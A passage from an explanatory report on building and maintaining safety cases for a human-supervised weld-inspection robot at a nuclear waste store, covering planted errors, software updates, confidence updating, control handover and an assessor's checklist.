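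The time an operator spends on each report is just as ambiguous. An operator who needed 60 seconds in the first month may need only 35 after a year because they have become more skilled. A drop in time is of little concern if the operator still catches the planted errors. If operators start to miss them, the site should check the number of reports in the queue as well as the operators' performance, since nobody has enough time to review forty reports properly at the end of a shift.

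A real missed crack should always prompt a review, but it doesn't necessarily refute the safety case, since a claimed rate of 1.45 undetected errors per 1,000 reports allows for 14 or 15 in 10,000. The review should establish whether the crack is of a kind that nobody had considered, such as one under a new type of paint. A change of staff, shift pattern or building conditions should also prompt a review, even if the logged figures stay the same.

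A list of signals covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes a way to find others. Designers or evaluators work through two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to assess how well a design helps people anticipate and control what happens in a range of scenarios. They record the context in which each assumption about human interaction holds. They can repeat the process alongside the safety case to update its evidence, and at other times to detect signs that the case needs revision.

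At the waste store, such a team might find that operators take the robot's slow approach as a sign that a difficult weld is coming. Nobody would have written that assumption down, and it would no longer hold with a faster robot. This process identifies claims to test, so it complements planted errors, which measure how often a claim fails.

### Software updates

A software update can invalidate evidence in the safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that outside companies maintain and may change without notice. The owner then can't assume that the system in use is still the one it assessed. A contract for the inspection robot should let the site refuse or delay updates, and the safety case should state which evidence each kind of change would invalidate.

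| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably survives |
|---|---|---|
| New software for judging welds | The robot's error rate, the choice of planted errors, the photograph test and the trial | The second camera's independence |
| New wording or layout | The photograph test, the trial and the proof of the display rule | The robot's error rate |
| New inspection camera | The robot's error rate, the photograph test and the timing study | The proof of the display rule |
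| Faster robot, with more reports a shift | The 60 free seconds, the robot's error rate and the trial | The second camera's independence |

Updates that improve the robot need this treatment too. Suppose an update halves the robot's errors to 1 report in 200, and the operators notice and start skipping 40% of reports. Undetected errors become 0.005 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 2.3 per 1,000 reports, so a site that met its target before the update no longer does.

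Software can help renew part of the safety argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues built PRISM2GSN, a tool for the formal part of a safety case. When an engineer saves a changed requirements file, the tool reruns the PRISM model checker, reads the results and rewrites the matching argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw a safety argument as linked boxes. Each requirement becomes a goal, with its formula and result attached.

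This prevents copying mistakes and out-of-date results, but the tool reproduces any mistake in a formula. A robot could satisfy the formula about radiation warnings by slowing down at only one in ten, and the tool would still turn that formula into a goal with a passing result.

The team has built only the part that works at the design stage. It plans to add monitors that would reopen a claim when an assumption fails in service, and labels that estimate how much effort each piece of evidence would take to renew. Those labels would matter at the waste store, where a computer can repeat a small proof in seconds but a new trial takes 60 operators and several weeks. If the site renewed only the evidence that is quick to renew, its safety case would have a recent date but still rely on old evidence about its operators.

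### Confidence that changes during use

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, offer a way to change the confidence in a claim as results come in. Each claim has three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. After *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

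If 60 operators all reject a planted error, belief in the claim that operators reject obvious errors is 60/62, or 0.97, and uncertainty is 0.03. As new batches of results arrive, belief rises slowly if there are no failures, but a batch with failures immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

Suppose operators accept 3 of the next 10 planted errors. Adding these counts to the earlier ones would give a belief of 67/72, or 0.93, which barely reflects the three failures. The batch taken alone has a disbelief of 3/12, or 0.25. If the penalty moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief, belief falls to 0.70. If operators then reject all ten planted errors in the next batch, belief rises only to 0.73.

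Losing confidence quickly and regaining it slowly suits a safety case, because a failure may be the first sign of a larger change. There is still little evidence that the method works in practice. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated it in a driving simulation, on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks, where the position of every cone was known. At the waste store, the right answer is known at once only for planted errors. The method also assumes that the batches are independent, which is doubtful when the same ten people produce all of them.

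Somebody has to decide how low the belief may fall before work stops, because a belief of 0.70 isn't the probability that the site meets its target. The belief can also rise for a bad reason, such as operators catching every planted error because they have learned to recognise the planted reports by an odd file name. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty the longer a site goes without fresh evidence, which would at least expose a site that had stopped planting errors. For a single claim, the rule based on 100 planted errors is easier to explain. The more elaborate method is useful when engineers want to see how one bad result affects all the claims above it.

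### Handing over control

The operator may also have to take over control from the robot. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that the essential test for a highly automated nuclear plant is whether control can pass between AI and human, in either direction, with acceptable risk. They define the hazard as an inadequate transfer of responsibilities that leads to a loss of control over radiological hazards. In a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was not completed, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

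Mascherona and colleagues used STPA to list how a handover can go wrong. The machine may request help too late, or the person may take over without understanding the state of the plant. The person may keep watching for a warning sign that has already appeared, or hand control back despite a warning sign. Making the risk acceptable requires dealing with the causes that can be found, applying established good practice, and adding safety margins for causes that have been missed. It may also require calculating the risk. The study lists too much and too little trust among the human causes, but doesn't estimate how often either would make a handover fail.

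Transferring control safely is easier at the waste store than at a reactor, because the store's robot can usually stop and wait. Engineers can make the robot halt as soon as the operator asks for control, and stay still until the display shows who has control and the operator gives a first command. This protects against an incomplete transfer without relying much on anyone's attention.

Steering skill doesn't help when the operator fails to notice that a takeover is needed. Bye asks whether people will still be able to intervene after long periods of only monitoring, and whether there can be human oversight "without human insight". The site can test this with its own operators by staging a slow drift towards a dummy container every month or so and recording how many take over in time. If an instructor announced the takeovers in advance, they would maintain steering skills but wouldn't test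 whether operators were watching.

### A coherent case that nobody understands

Planted errors, automatic proofs and running confidence figures will make the safety case larger, and software may write much of it. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that such a case can look coherent without anyone understanding it. People also overestimate how well they understand complicated things until they are asked to explain them step by step. A fluent, computer-written safety case could therefore mislead an assessor in much the same way that a fluent report about a weld could mislead an operator.

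Guidance from the University of York on generative AI adds that the value of some safety documents is the insight people gain while making them, which nobody can judge from the finished document. If software fills in the hazard table for the waste store, the table may be good, but the team may never have thought about why an operator might ignore an alarm.

Bloomfield proposes two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, contains the argument that the people making a decision understand enough to make it, along with their assumptions and remaining doubts. The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which each participant explains what they understand and why that is sufficient, so that others can challenge it. For example, the manager of the waste store might write that the 1.45 comes from a formula that assumes operators either look properly or don't look at all. No real operator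 is like that, but the simplification makes it easy to see that the case fails when more than 11% of reports go unchecked. Bloomfield, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, regards such simplifications as a necessary part of understanding, provided that people know where the simplifications stop being true enough.

Another proposal is "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and questions that make reviewers work through the reasoning. Bloomfield also suggests testing reviewers by giving them a plausible argument with a planted logical flaw, having them retell a formal argument as a plain story, or taking away the software to see whether they can still defend the case.

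Bloomfield describes this work as preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions. People could easily end up copying a Personal Understanding Statement from the previous year's. The tests are more promising because a reviewer can fail them.

### A checklist for an assessor

1. Does the case cover the decisions people make from the robot's data, or only its movements? The list of assumptions is the quickest place to find out.
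2. Do the hazards include false beliefs of both kinds, such as a cracked weld that the operator thinks is sound and a sound one that the operator thinks is cracked?
3. For each number that depends on a person, who measured it, when, and with which version of the robot and its display?
4. Does the evidence show how many wrong reports operators accepted and how many correct ones they overruled? A trust score or an average accuracy can't replace either figure.
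5. How many different operators took part, and does the analysis treat ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people?
6. Did the planted errors match the robot's real mistakes in difficulty, type of weld and stated confidence?
7. How did operators perform on the same photographs without the robot's verdict?
8. How far can each number worsen before the case fails? For the waste store, with the other numbers unchanged, the limits are 11% of reports skipped, 16% of cracks missed or 13.8 wrong reports per 1,000.
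9. Which result would make the site stop relying on its operators' checks, and who has the authority to act on it during a night shift?
10. Can the supplier change the software without the site's agreement?
11. When did each operator last notice an unannounced problem and take over in time?
12. Which defeaters remain open? A case that lists none deserves more suspicion than one that lists five.
13. Can the person who signs the case explain, without notes or software, how it could turn out to be wrong?
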